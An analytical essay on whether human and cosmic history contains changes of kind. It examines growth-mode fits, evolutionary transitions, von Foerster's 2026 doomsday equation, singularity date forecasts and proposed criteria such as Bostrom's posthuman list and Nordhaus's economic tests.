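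g = (r₁xᵃ + r₂yᵃ) / (xᵃ + yᵃ)

This is a weighted average that shifts from r₁ to r₂ along an S-shaped curve. The growth rate takes 4.39 / (a(r₂ − r₁)) years to go from 10% to 90% of the way. The first four rows below are Hanson's fitted values, and the last two follow from them.

| | Hunting to farming | Farming to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Old doubling time | 224,000 years | 909 years |
| New doubling time | 909 years | 6.3 years |
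| Value of a | 2.4 | 0.094 |
| Date when the new mode overtakes the old | 4856 BC | AD 2020 |
| Length of the transition | About 2,400 years | About 430 years |
| Length in new doubling times | 2.7 | 68 |

Hanson describes the change to farming as sharp and the change to industry as smooth. This is true if we measure each transition against the doubling time of the new mode, but in calendar years the farming transition took more than five times as long as the industrial one. He explains the difference by competition. Farmers and hunters needed the same land and labour, so farming largely replaced hunting, whereas better farming freed workers for industry and industry supplied farmers with better tools.

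The figures in the industrial column are less certain than they look. In the sum of four curves, industry doubles output every 15 years and has dominated since 1903. In the preferred version, it doubles output every 6.3 years and takes over only in 2020. The two fits have almost the same average error, at 1.8 and 1.7 per cent, so the date of the takeover is uncertain by more than a century, even though this is the best-documented part of the series. The preferred version also implies that world output should have been growing by nearly 6 per cent a year in 2020, rising towards more than 11 per cent. Actual growth has averaged between 3 and 4 per cent since 2000, which is closer to the version he rejected.

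### How much the ancient data can show

The older figures are much worse. For the hunting era, Hanson replaced three old estimates with two newer ones: about 10,000 people two million years ago, and half a million sometime between 1 million and 500,000 BC. The first figure comes from researchers using genetic evidence, who said only that they could not reject exponential growth from then until 10,000 BC. With so few points, many other curves would fit equally well.

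DeLong's population figures from 10,000 BC onward drew on Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). In *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, Guinnane (2021) finds that the atlas's numbers before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. McEvedy and Jones gave 35 per cent of countries the same figure for population growth between the years 1 and 1000. They also defended their world total for AD 1 by arguing that it fitted better on an "exponentially rising curve". Hanson's finding of steady exponential growth in the farming era may therefore reflect an assumption that McEvedy and Jones built into the data.

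The eras would still differ greatly in speed even if the data contained large errors, though. At Hanson's farming rate, output doubled about 7.2 times between 4856 BC and 1700. If the starting figure were wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the number of doublings would change by one, and the doubling time would be between about 800 and 1,060 years. Growth in the hunting era would still be more than two hundred times slower. But the data cannot show whether growth switched from one steady rate to another or sped up all along.

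Hanson has since changed his mind about how smooth the transition to farming was. In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he calls the data on foragers and early farmers "pretty poor" and expects the farming and industrial transitions to have been about equally smooth. In his revised account, growth sped up from around 100,000 years ago until farming was near full speed about 5,000 years ago, much as it sped up from 1600 to 1900. That makes the farming transition about 95,000 years long instead of 2,400, so the forager of 12,000 years ago was living late in the transition, not before it.

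Some participants in an online discussion, *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, doubted that the fits could decide the matter, and asked what could have caused a sudden change. One suggested a simple mechanism for farming, in which total food is the sum of "food we make" and "food we find". If the first grows steadily from almost nothing and the second hardly grows, total growth speeds up when the first becomes large enough to matter, even if nothing unusual happens at that moment.

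The same participant thought that industry had no equally simple explanation. Another listed seven differences between farming and industrial economies, including energy sources, schooling, financial institutions and attitudes to commerce. The first replied that a long list makes a sudden change harder to explain, because all seven would have to change together. If they changed at different times, growth would have sped up gradually. The second answered that the seven do seem to have changed within the same few centuries, perhaps because one set off another, but admitted that accounts of how this happened are never very satisfying.

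Hanson suggests that scale plays the role of temperature. A new mode may be impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. He also looks for early signs of the new mode within the old economy. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was taking about a century to double. He considers this weak evidence that industrial growth depends on networks of specialists who share knowledge.

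If Hanson is right, industry differs from farming in how people pass on what they discover, and the faster growth results from that difference. Without such an explanation, a new growth rate doesn't establish a difference of kind. Hanson also counts three past jumps in the rate of growth, the earliest from the slow enlargement of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. He extrapolates from them to a next mode in which output doubles every one to three weeks, but three jumps are very few to infer a rule from.

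### When parts become a whole

Biologists have looked for changes of kind in how living things are organised. In 1995 John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in evolution, including the origins of complex cells and of multicellular bodies. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* quotes their main criterion, a change in how "information is stored and transmitted". Maynard Smith and Szathmáry also noticed that, after a transition, things that once replicated independently could often replicate only as parts of something larger. For example, the mitochondria that release energy in our cells descend from free-living bacteria but can no longer live outside a cell.

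The last item on their list was the change from primate societies to human societies with language. It meets the criterion about information but not the one about replication, because people who speak can still have children without becoming parts of a larger organism.

West, Fisher and colleagues (2015), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality*, exclude language, sex and the genetic code from the major transitions. They require that the parts can replicate only as members of the larger unit, and that the parts have so little conflict that the whole can count as a single organism. Honeybees and leaf-cutter ants meet both requirements, while humans and slime moulds meet neither. West and colleagues accept that the steps of a transition may have no clear borders, so their test separates two kinds of thing without requiring a sharp moment of change.

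In *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, Szathmáry (2015) keeps "societies with natural language" on his revised list of major transitions. His best reason is the number of different messages that language can pass on. A new system of inheritance usually begins with a few types of message, far fewer than the number of individuals, and later can combine its elements in more ways than there have ever been individuals to use them. A monkey with six alarm calls has only six messages, while a person with 1,000 words can form 10³⁰ ten-word strings. Even if only one string in a billion makes sense, that leaves about ten billion sentences for every human being who has ever lived.

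The case for language as a difference of kind is strong, even though our ancestors may have acquired words and grammar gradually. Szathmáry adds that nobody claimed all the transitions would share every feature. That is fair, but it makes it harder to justify leaving other changes off the list. Writing, for example, also changed how people store information, yet he does not give it a transition of its own. Language also cannot distinguish the forager from the city dweller, because both have it.

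Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, looks for a transition within the past 12,000 years and places it at the rise of cities rather than the start of farming. Carmel tracks the size of the largest society, the number of occupations in it, and whether a small group could leave it and survive alone. Foragers had two to four roles. The first Mesopotamian cities, about 5,800 years ago, had more than ten occupations, Egypt had over 60 about 1,900 years later, and a current American list has 5,412. Carmel thinks a few families of early farmers could still have left and started a new society, as the Polynesians who settled Easter Island did much later. Most city dwellers could not, because no small group had all the necessary skills.

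Carmel admits that no data show how often groups broke away in the distant past. The claim that separation became almost impossible in every city-state and kingdom also fits craftsmen better than peasants, who made up most of the population of early states and grew their own food. West and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion about dependence partly because they ask whether people can reproduce outside the group, which is easier than maintaining a whole way of life.

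A more basic objection is that societies rarely reproduce. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that natural selection can build a new kind of individual only if many of them exist and leave offspring that inherit their traits. Bodies and beehives do this. Societies sometimes found colonies, but mostly they grow or last longer. He draws on the biologist Daniel McShea, who argues that people belong to several overlapping groups and that their specialisation is mostly reversible. Unlike a nerve cell, for example, a weaver can change roles and become a soldier.

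This seems to rule out calling a society an organism, but a society could change in kind without becoming one. Nejad Kourki allows that human history may contain major transitions in a broader sense, as long as the explanations rely on processes that suit societies.

### Eight thresholds from the Big Bang

The historian David Christian uses "threshold" even more broadly, for a point at which existing ingredients combine under suitable conditions into something more complex with new properties. Big History, the field he named, tells the history of the universe and of humanity as one story, and Eden counts it among the attempts to describe physical, biological and cultural change with one pattern. The standard version has eight thresholds: the Big Bang, the first stars, the heavier chemical elements, the Earth and the solar system, life, human beings with their capacity for collective learning,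 farming, and the modern revolution.

Scientists discovered these changes, but historians chose which ones to count as thresholds. A ball of gas either becomes hot enough to sustain nuclear fusion or it does not, whether or not a historian lists the change. The eight thresholds include none between the origin of life and the arrival of humans, a gap of more than three billion years that contains complex cells, multicellular bodies and most of the transitions on the biologists' list. Three of the eight fall within the last few hundred thousand years. This selection is sensible for a course for human students, but a historian more interested in bacteria would choose different thresholds.

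If separate authors kept arriving at the same list of milestones, that would be some evidence that they had discovered it. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) compares two published lists of milestones in the history of the universe and life. Both produce curves of the same general shape, but the number that sets how readily new milestones follow from old ones is 0.670 for one list and 0.837 for the other. Bellina and colleagues think these values are close enough to suggest a similar underlying process. The values might also be close because the compilers learned from similar books, and because recent events are easier to tell apart than ancient ones.

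### Where farming and industry stand

Applied to the two transitions that most authors agree on, the marks give these results:

| Mark of a change of kind | Farming | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Much faster growth | Yes | Yes |
| Quick transition, measured in new doubling times | Yes in Hanson's original fit, no in his later account | No |
| New system for passing on information | No | Possibly, if Hanson is right about scientific networks |
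| A larger unit that reproduces as a whole | No | No |
| Small groups can no longer live apart | Not until cities | Already true of cities, and much more widely true afterwards |
| Big History threshold | Yes | Yes |

Farming and industry both easily meet the growth test, but neither meets the strict biological one. The best evidence for a new system of information comes from language, which arose long before farming. The best evidence that people had become inseparable from their society comes from the first cities, which appeared thousands of years after farming began. No single point in the past 12,000 years shows all the marks together.

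There is another reason to call farming and industry changes of kind, and it resembles the beach more than the hillside. Foragers could eat only what they found, and farmers added food they grew. Miners likewise added coal to the energy that Wrigley's organic economies got from plants and animals. In both cases the new source began as a tiny share of the total, grew gradually, and eventually took society past a limit that more of the old source could not have removed. This is a better reason than any doubling time, and it does not depend on identifying the year of the change.

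## Predicting the date from growth curves

Some forecasters have tried to calculate the year of a threshold by extending a curve until it shoots upwards, a practice older than computers. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes how the American historian Henry Adams started from the rate at which coal output was doubling. He concluded in 1909 that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. A quantity that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so he could not have derived that date from coal output alone.

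### How a curve reaches infinity

Hyperbolic growth does reach infinity at a definite date. Suppose that the percentage growth rate of a population N rises in proportion to N, perhaps because more people have more ideas. Total growth is then proportional to N²:

dN/dt = aN²

where a is a constant. Dividing both sides by N² and integrating gives −1/N = at + c, where c is another constant. If t* is the time at which the right-hand side reaches zero, then

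N = 1 / (a(t* − t))

As t approaches t*, the bracket shrinks towards zero and N grows without limit. The population doubles each time the years remaining halve. With 64 years left, it doubles in 32 years, then in 16, then in 8, so infinitely many doublings fit into the 64 years.

The percentage growth rate at any moment is aN, which equals 1/(t* − t). A population growing by 2 per cent a year therefore has 50 years left before t*. More generally, if dN/dt = aN^(1+B), where B measures how strongly size speeds up growth, the time left is 1 divided by B times the current growth rate. At 2 per cent growth, this gives 50 years if B is 1, 100 years if B is 0.5 and 500 years if B is 0.1. If B is zero, growth is exponential and there is no date. The present growth rate is fairly easy to measure, but predicting the date also requires an estimate of B, usually from centuries of poor data.

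### Friday, 13 November 2026

The most famous calculation of this kind appeared in *Science* on 4 November 1960. The usual assumption that crowding slows growth works well for fruit flies in milk bottles, but von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, thought people might be different because they communicate. Humanity could form ever larger coalitions until it was in effect a single player in a game against nature, and each extra person would make the others more productive.

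To test this, the three authors, all from the electrical engineering department at the University of Illinois, collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the simple case above. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7 per cent, and the date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. The decimal .87 falls in the middle of November, and the 13th was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke.

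According to the paper's subtitle, population would approach infinity "if it grows as it has grown in the last two millenia". Two weeks later, Science News omitted this condition from its headline, *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

Von Foerster and colleagues also ran the formula backwards and found that the population would have been one, a "hypothetical Adam", about 200 billion years ago, which is far longer than any astronomer's estimate of the age of the universe. They were more confident about the future, because they had to extend the curve only 4 per cent beyond their last observation. Over that extension, 4 per cent of two thousand years, the curve rises from under 3 billion people to infinity.

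### When the formula failed

The table compares the formula with approximate United Nations estimates. The growth rates are for a single year.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Growth by the formula | Actual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 1974 | 3.5 billion | 4.0 billion | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | 1.3% |
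| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14.4% | 1.0% |

The formula's population totals held up until the 1990s, as people usually say, but its growth rates went wrong much earlier. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the formula began to falter around 1993, and Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that population was still ahead of it in 1994, halfway to the date. But actual growth peaked at a little over 2 per cent in the 1960s and then fell, while the formula requires it to keep rising. The totals stayed close for another twenty years because the real population was about 14 per cent ahead of the formula in 1974, and the curve needed that long to catch up.

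The dates of successive doublings show the same break. *News just in* (Hart, 2026) gives 1926 for 2 billion people, 1974 for 4 billion and 2022 for 8 billion. Both doublings took 48 years, but under hyperbolic growth the second would have taken about half as long as the first. The formula reaches 8 billion in 2003.

The curve is based on the assumption that population grows faster when more people produce better technology. Technology improved, but as people became richer, they chose to have fewer children. Hart reports that since 1960 the average number of births per woman has fallen from five to 2.2, and the birth rate from 32 to 16 per thousand people. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, attributes most of the decline to rising living standards, which gave people other things they preferred to do.

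Slashdot's *A 1960 Paper Published In Science Predicts World Will End Next Month* (2026) quotes two verdicts on the 1960 forecast. In 1962 the public health expert Harold Dorn expected it to be proved unreliable in record time. He was wrong, since its population totals stayed within about 13 per cent of the true figures for forty years. In October 2026 the economist Javier Birchenall called its failure a warning about extrapolating from "historically exceptional circumstances".

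By then the formula was giving absurd results. TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026) put the actual population at about 8.3 billion, while the formula gives nearly 2 trillion. Demographers had pointed out in 1960 that the human population cannot double in less than the nine months a baby takes to develop. The formula requires it to do so from about May 2025, well before the predicted infinity, starting from a population of 120 billion.

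Much of the comment last month concerned whether von Foerster meant his prediction seriously. Cohen complained to Gibbs that von Foerster had not considered that people might choose smaller families. This is a fair criticism of the equation but not of the paper, which ends by proposing smaller families. It calls for a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism to hold the population steady. By its calculation, this would require halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Birth rates have since fallen by about that much, mostly without central control.

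The complexity scientist Luis Rocha discussed the paper with von Foerster, who died in 2002. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, Rocha (2026) says the date was tongue-in-cheek and that von Foerster wanted people to act before limited resources forced them to. The paper supports this reading. Rocha also thinks the paper was meant to show that past data cannot predict a system that regulates itself. The text offers less support for this, since it includes the claim that "we can predict doomsday within approximately 10 years", although that may have been part of the joke.

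### What Charlemagne would have predicted

The 1960 paper defended its date with a backtest, a check of how well the method would have worked at earlier times. Using the formula and the population figures available in his time, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30. The paper attributed these results to "simple calculations" but did not show them.

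Bellina and colleagues repeat the backtest in their study of growth models, but they change its meaning. In their version, Charlemagne, with data up to 800 CE, would have placed the singularity 300 years ahead, at about 1100, and Napoleon would have placed it 30 years ahead of his own time. In the original, Charlemagne's date could be anywhere from about 1727 to 2327. The difference matters because a method that always gave a date soon after the forecaster's time would be worthless, while one that slowly converged on a single date might be detecting something real.

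The original backtest is still much weaker evidence than it looks. The errors shrink mainly because the date gets closer. An error of 300 years is about a quarter of the time left until 2026 in 800, and 110 years is about a quarter of the time left in 1600. The error for Napoleon is about a seventh of the time left in his day, and the ten-year error allowed in the original forecast is also about a seventh of the time then left. More importantly, the backtest measures each ruler's predicted date against 2026, which was itself only a forecast. It shows that the older population figures lie near the same curve as the newer ones, but it could not show that anything would happen in 2026.

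Bellina and colleagues draw a sound conclusion from their inaccurate version. They find that the fitted date can vary greatly with the choice of the last observation, and that the statistical error makes a reliable estimate "almost impossible". For example, world population was growing by about 2 per cent a year in the mid-1960s. By the rule about time remaining, that rate leaves 50 years on a simple hyperbola, so a forecaster who relied on the latest growth rate would have chosen a date around 2015.

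They also show that the infinity depends on treating growth as continuous. If population changes in steps, such as once a year, each step adds a finite number of people to a finite total. The total may become enormous but never infinite, so the model can be run past the supposed date of the singularity.

### Roodman's model of world output

In 2020 David Roodman, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, applied the same approach to the world economy in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, using data from 10,000 BC onward. He let the growth rate rise with the size of the economy, as von Foerster had with population, but added random shocks. The model therefore produced a range of possible futures instead of a single curve. Nearly all of them eventually reached infinite output, with a median date of 2047.

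Roodman took the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run, because growth that feeds on itself does not settle at a steady rate. Such an economy might collapse or grow explosively for a time, but he did not believe that output could become infinite. When he added natural resources that production could use up, output in the model could fall instead of rise.

Treating the infinity as a symptom is more reasonable than treating it as a forecast, but that interpretation relies on the same feedback that failed for population. World output grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has grown more slowly since 2000, so it too has stopped accelerating. The oldest figures are also no more reliable than the ones behind Hanson's growth modes. The acceleration would resume only if something other than population growth turned extra output into extra ideas. AI that does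 research could do this, but we can't tell from data that predate AI whether it will.

### Dates for superhuman intelligence

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, which is still four years away. He relied partly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, but he did not fit a curve that reached infinity between those dates. Ten years earlier, according to Fisher and Severini, he had argued that people could be more certain of the singularity than of the process that would produce it.

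Kurzweil (2005) gives the date as 2045 in a chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* about matching the computing capacity of the human brain. He chose that year because he expected the machine intelligence produced in it to be a billion times as powerful as all human intelligence in 2005. If he had required it to be only a million times as powerful, the date would have been about ten years earlier, assuming capacity doubles every year. Fisher and Severini describe the same event as the fusion of human and artificial intelligence, which might happen before machines reached that level, or never.

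Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, calculates two dates from one model. He calls it a weak singularity when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong one when it approaches infinity. While people design the machines, machine intelligence A grows exponentially. Once it matches its designers, it takes over their work, and growth becomes hyperbolic:

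dA/dt = kA²

As an illustration, he uses processor speed as a stand-in for intelligence and assumes that it doubles every 18 months and that human brains start 100 times ahead. On these assumptions, machines catch up after about ten years, and their speed becomes infinite about two years later. If brains started 1,000 times ahead, both dates would be only about five years later, because the machines' speed would keep doubling.

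The date therefore depends heavily on the exponent and little on the size of the human lead. Kendiukhov shows that if the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of A, machine intelligence never becomes infinite. He adds that we cannot tell from growth so far which rule will apply, because people have been doing the design work.

| Forecast | Date | What is supposed to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | By 2025 | The line of progress points straight up |
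| Von Foerster and colleagues | 2026, give or take 5.5 years | The formula for population reaches infinity |
| Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | Greater-than-human intelligence arrives |
| Kendiukhov, weak singularity | About 2030 | Machines match human intelligence |
| Kendiukhov, strong singularity | About 2032 | The formula for machine intelligence reaches infinity |
| Kurzweil | 2045 | A year's new machine intelligence is a billion times all human intelligence in 2005 |
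| Roodman | 2047 (median) | The formula for world output reaches infinity |

The closeness of these dates proves very little. An event could meet Vinge's criterion without any growth curve becoming steep, and population could have soared in 2026 without anyone building an intelligent machine.

### Ceilings and milestones

The physicist Theodore Modis argues that no such curve can continue, because anything that grows exponentially is in the early part of an S-curve. He estimates that by the time a trend has a serious effect on society, it has already reached about 7 to 13 per cent of its ceiling, so it can grow by at most another factor of 14, which would be far too little for a singularity.

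Modis is right that growth in a finite world must end, and Kurzweil agrees. Kurzweil expects each technology to level off and another to replace it, producing a "cascade of S-curves", and he thinks the whole process will reach its limit only after the singularity. Modis replies that the cascade forms a larger S-curve, which also has a ceiling. This rules out infinite growth, which Kurzweil did not predict. To rule out a singularity in 2045, Modis would have to show that the ceiling is lower than the level Kurzweil chose for it.

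His own ceilings have not been reliable. A ceiling can be as sensitive to the choice of data as the date of an infinity. An S-curve he fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off below 10 billion, but one he fitted to population since the time of Christ approaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion around the year 2700. He also thought that internet use in the United States had reached its ceiling at 72 per cent of the population, but more than nine in ten Americans now use the internet.

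Modis has a better objection to the lists of milestones that some forecasters use instead of population or output. He compiled the milestones that Kurzweil charted, and he admits their weaknesses. He took 302 events from 15 timelines, of which only 12 were independent. One timeline consisted of his own guesses, and he supplied the dates for another. Part of the data came from an assignment that a biology professor posted online for a class.

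He fitted an exponential curve to these milestones, which put the next one in 2009 and one every six days by 2022. An S-curve put the next one in 2033. Writing in 2012, he saw no obvious candidate since 2000 and preferred the S-curve. Someone compiling the list today would probably add the AI systems of the early 2020s, which match neither prediction because they came between the two dates.

He then considered whether there had been any acceleration. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on his list because it was as important as the internet, and he wondered whether people in a thousand years would have heard of either. Recent events are easier to remember, so any list is likely to become denser towards its end.

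The choice of events could produce a date by itself, even if nothing had been accelerating. Suppose a historian picks one event from about 10,000 years ago, one from 1,000 years ago, one from 100 and one from 10. The gaps shrink in proportion to the time before the present, which is the pattern of a hyperbola that reaches infinity at the present. A historian who did the same in 1500 would get a date near 1500. The fitted dates for the two lists that Bellina and colleagues compared, one of them Modis's, are 2029 and 2027. Both lists were compiled in the early years of this century, so one would expect dates of about that period even without any acceleration. This objection is stronger than Kelly's point about exponential curves, because here the observer affects the data as well as the way the graph looks. It does not apply to population, because an observer counts people rather than choosing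 which of them were important.

### Dates within a lifetime

Forecasters may also have personal reasons for preferring certain dates. In 1993 Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, listed colleagues who had publicly predicted that people would copy their minds into computers. She found that the predicted dates roughly matched the years in which the forecasters would turn seventy. Kevin Kelly later named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law, after her and the journalist Joel Garreau. It holds that people tend to predict that a favourable technology will arrive at the latest date when they could still expect to live to see it.

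The original evidence was anecdotal. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea on 95 predictions of human-level AI. The predicted dates fell both well before and well after the forecasters' expected deaths, with no sign of the pattern. However, over a third of the forecasters put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, regardless of when they were writing. A prediction in that range seems important but can't be checked soon.

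The forecasters in this section fit the law poorly. Von Foerster's predicted doomsday would have been his 115th birthday, though the law concerns only favourable predictions. Vinge would have been 60 at the start of his window and 85 at the end, and he died in 2024, before the question was settled. Kurzweil was twelve in 1960, so he would be about 97 in 2045, which is older than most people of his age can expect to live to, but he also expects medicine to extend his life. If forecasters can change their own life expectancy to suit the forecast, almost any date could fit the law. A forecaster who hopes to live to see an event may still be right about when it will happen.

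### A failed infinity as a sign of change

Some scientists defend these curves even though nothing reaches infinity. Kendiukhov quotes the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who held that singularities are "mathematical idealizations" that "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". On this view, the curve shows that the present pattern of growth cannot last, and the date at which it reaches infinity is a rough estimate of when that pattern will end.

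World population supports the first half of this. Its growth accelerated for most of two thousand years, then peaked and began to slow. Kendiukhov dates the end of the hyperbolic trend to about 1970. This was a real change in how societies work, because greater wealth had once led people to raise more children and now went with having fewer. Anyone who concluded from the curve in 1960 that the trend had to end before 2026 would have been right.

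But they would not have known when. Growth peaked some sixty years before the date in the formula and only a few years after the paper came out. They also could not have told whether famine, war or contraception would end the trend. Bellina and colleagues point out that the equations leave out whatever limits growth, so the date when they become infinite has almost nothing to do with when those limits take effect. An infinity gives only a deadline by which growth must have stopped following the equations. Roodman's 2047 is also such a deadline, and an explosion of machine research, an economic collapse or fifty more years of ordinary slow growth would all be consistent with it.

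## Writing the criterion in advance

A forecast such as Roodman's 2047 gives a date but doesn't specify what will have happened by then. The alternative is to describe the outcome without predicting when it will occur. Anyone can then check from time to time whether the description fits, without extrapolating a curve. It is hard to write a description that can still be checked after the world has changed in ways its author did not expect.

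### Bostrom's list and a forager's copy

In 2007 Bostrom made one of the most specific attempts. In *The Future of Humanity*, he counts a society as having reached a "posthuman condition" if at least one of these is true:

- The population is greater than one trillion people.
- Life expectancy is greater than 500 years.
- A large fraction of people have cognitive capacities more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum.
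- Most people have near-complete control over what they see, hear and feel, most of the time.
- Psychological suffering has become rare.
- Some other change of comparable size or depth has occurred.

Bostrom's list describes whole societies, whereas his definition of posthuman capacities describes individuals. The list doesn't require any change in human biology, so a trillion ordinary people would be enough to satisfy it. Bostrom admitted that the list was vague and arbitrary.

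Bostrom had a reason for including population and life expectancy. *Nick Bostrom*, a draft introduction to his work, quotes a passage in which he calls them "basic parameters of the human condition" and attributes much of their long-run change to technology. He adds that most of the differences between our lives and those of our hunter-gatherer forebears come from technology, defined broadly enough to include language and double-entry bookkeeping. So it is fair to ask how the list would have worked for one of those forebears.

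In 2007, the world had about 6.7 billion people and a life expectancy of about 67 years. Bostrom was therefore asking for about 150 times the population or about 7.5 times the life expectancy. Suppose a forager in 10,000 BCE had written the same list with those multiples. The population then is commonly estimated at 5 million, and Muehlhauser puts life expectancy before industry at 25 to 30 years.

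| | Bostrom's figure | Multiple of the 2007 value | Forager's figure | World in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 trillion | About 150 | 750 million | 8.3 billion |
| Life expectancy | 500 years | About 7.5 | 190 to 225 years | About 73 years |

We easily pass the forager's test for population but fall far short on the one for life expectancy. The population passed the threshold of 750 million around 1750, when most people still farmed by hand and lived no longer than foragers had. That date is very uncertain because estimates of the population in 10,000 BCE run from 1 million to 10 million. The threshold was passed in about 200 BCE if the lowest estimate is right, and in the late nineteenth century if the highest is.

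The forager could also have copied Bostrom's numbers unchanged, and we would then fail both tests. A trillion people and 500 years are absolute criteria, and turning them into multiples makes them relative. Both versions are reasonable copies of the list, but they lead to opposite conclusions about the same world.

The condition about cognition is already relative, and it gets harder to meet as the population grows, because the cleverest person in a larger population is likely to be further above the average. If ability follows a bell curve, the cleverest of 5 million people will be about 5.1 standard deviations above the average, and the cleverest of 6.7 billion about 6.3. Bostrom's contemporaries would therefore have to improve more than the forager's contemporaries.

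Even the threshold of a trillion people is ambiguous. The United Nations expects the population to peak at a little over 10 billion this century, so biological people are unlikely to reach a trillion soon. But if someone ran a trillion copies of a digital mind, we would have to decide whether the copies were people before we could say whether the world had met the criterion.

None of the first five conditions mentions machines, although the same essay lists whether machine intelligence will surpass biological intelligence as one of the fundamental questions about our future. If superhuman AI ran the world while 8 billion people lived to about 75 and suffered as much as they do now, that world could qualify only under the last condition. Bostrom needed that condition to avoid missing something important, but it means that someone has to judge afterwards which changes are comparable to the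 first five.

### Any one, all or the average

When meeting any one condition is enough, the easiest condition determines the result. The forager would have to call us posthuman because of our population alone, even though we fall far short on life expectancy and suffering is still common. Adding another condition can only make such a test easier to pass. Eden's checklist for a singularity instead requires acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence together, so each extra requirement makes it harder to satisfy.

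The rule for combining conditions can matter more than the evidence. In *The Advent of Technological Singularity*, Lara, Lizcano and colleagues (2019) at the Madrid Open University proposed what they called an objective measure of how close the singularity is. They listed nine abilities, including learning, creativity and initiative, and seven achievements of AI, such as Deep Blue's victory at chess. They gave each ability a starting probability of 50 per cent, raised it according to how strongly they thought each achievement supported it, and averaged the nine results. They concluded that there was an 83 per cent probability that machines would surpass human intelligence.

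The estimates for six of the nine abilities ended above 90 per cent, and one reached 60. The other two stayed at 50 because none of the achievements were relevant to them. A machine that surpassed human intelligence would presumably need all nine. If the abilities are independent, the chance of having all of them is the product of the nine figures, about 14 per cent, while the chance of having at least one is above 99.999 per cent. So the same subjective estimates can support almost any answer. Lara and colleagues also included only successes, so their figure could never fall.

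### Measuring from the ceiling

Bostrom later proposed a criterion that does not refer to the past. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) defines technological maturity as having capabilities that give close to the maximum feasible economic productivity and control over nature. A forager and a city dweller would judge their societies against the same maximum, much as they would on the Kardashev scale.

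Lighting shows how much the two approaches can differ. Nordhaus estimated that a wood fire gives about 0.002 lumens of light per watt, and the best LED bulbs now give about 200, a 100,000-fold improvement. But no lamp can give more than 683 lumens per watt, the figure for pure green light, and the limit for white light is lower still. Lighting has therefore improved enormously compared with a wood fire, but it has little room left to improve before it reaches the physical limit.

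Physicists know a few other ceilings, such as the least energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information, and present chips use many thousands of times as much. Nobody knows the ceiling for medicine, teaching or scientific discovery, so we can't say what fraction of it we have reached. In these fields, a large improvement shows that a society was not yet mature, but a long period without one proves very little. Early humans ran out of ideas and made much the same kind of stone hand axe for over a million years, though they were nowhere near the limit of what people could do.

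Kendiukhov prefers an even stricter criterion. He finds most definitions of the singularity ambiguous because people can measure machine intelligence, and compare it with human intelligence, in different ways. He therefore uses his strong definition, in which machine intelligence approaches infinity. Any event that met it would also meet every weaker definition, so nobody could mistake an ordinary change for a singularity. But he accepts that nothing can become infinite, so this test would miss every real transition.

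### Tests from the economy

Economists have tried to find signs that would appear before growth took off. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), Nordhaus mainly considered whether information technology can replace the other things people buy and the other inputs firms use.

A simplified version of the reasoning uses two sectors. If information goods make up a share s of the economy, total growth is

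g = s·g₁ + (1 − s)·g₂

where g₁ is the growth rate of information goods and g₂ that of everything else. Suppose that g₁ is 10 per cent a year and g₂ is 1 per cent. If s is 5 per cent, the whole economy grows by 1.45 per cent a year. If s rises to 50 per cent, it grows by 5.5 per cent. Rapid progress in computing therefore speeds up the economy only if computing takes a growing share of it.

That share often shrinks instead. When light became extremely cheap, people used far more but spent a smaller part of their income on it, so further improvements in lighting added less and less to total growth. The same could happen to computation if people still need houses, food and other people's time. Similarly, growth can take off only if machines and software can take over the work of production without running short of something they cannot replace.

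Nordhaus looked for signs that these shares were moving in the right direction, such as faster productivity growth and more of national income going to the owners of capital. As Kendiukhov reports, the results tended to show the singularity was not near, and a 2021 revision of the paper reached the same conclusion. The data predate the AI systems of the past few years, so they are weak evidence about the present. But anyone can repeat the tests when new statistics come out, and Nordhaus explained in advance why each result would matter.

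Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, used a simpler criterion in a 2021 report on whether AI could cause explosive growth, which he defined as growth in world output of more than 30 per cent a year. That is roughly ten times the recent rate, and at 30 per cent output doubles every 2.6 years. The definition is easy to apply, and growth has clearly not reached the threshold.

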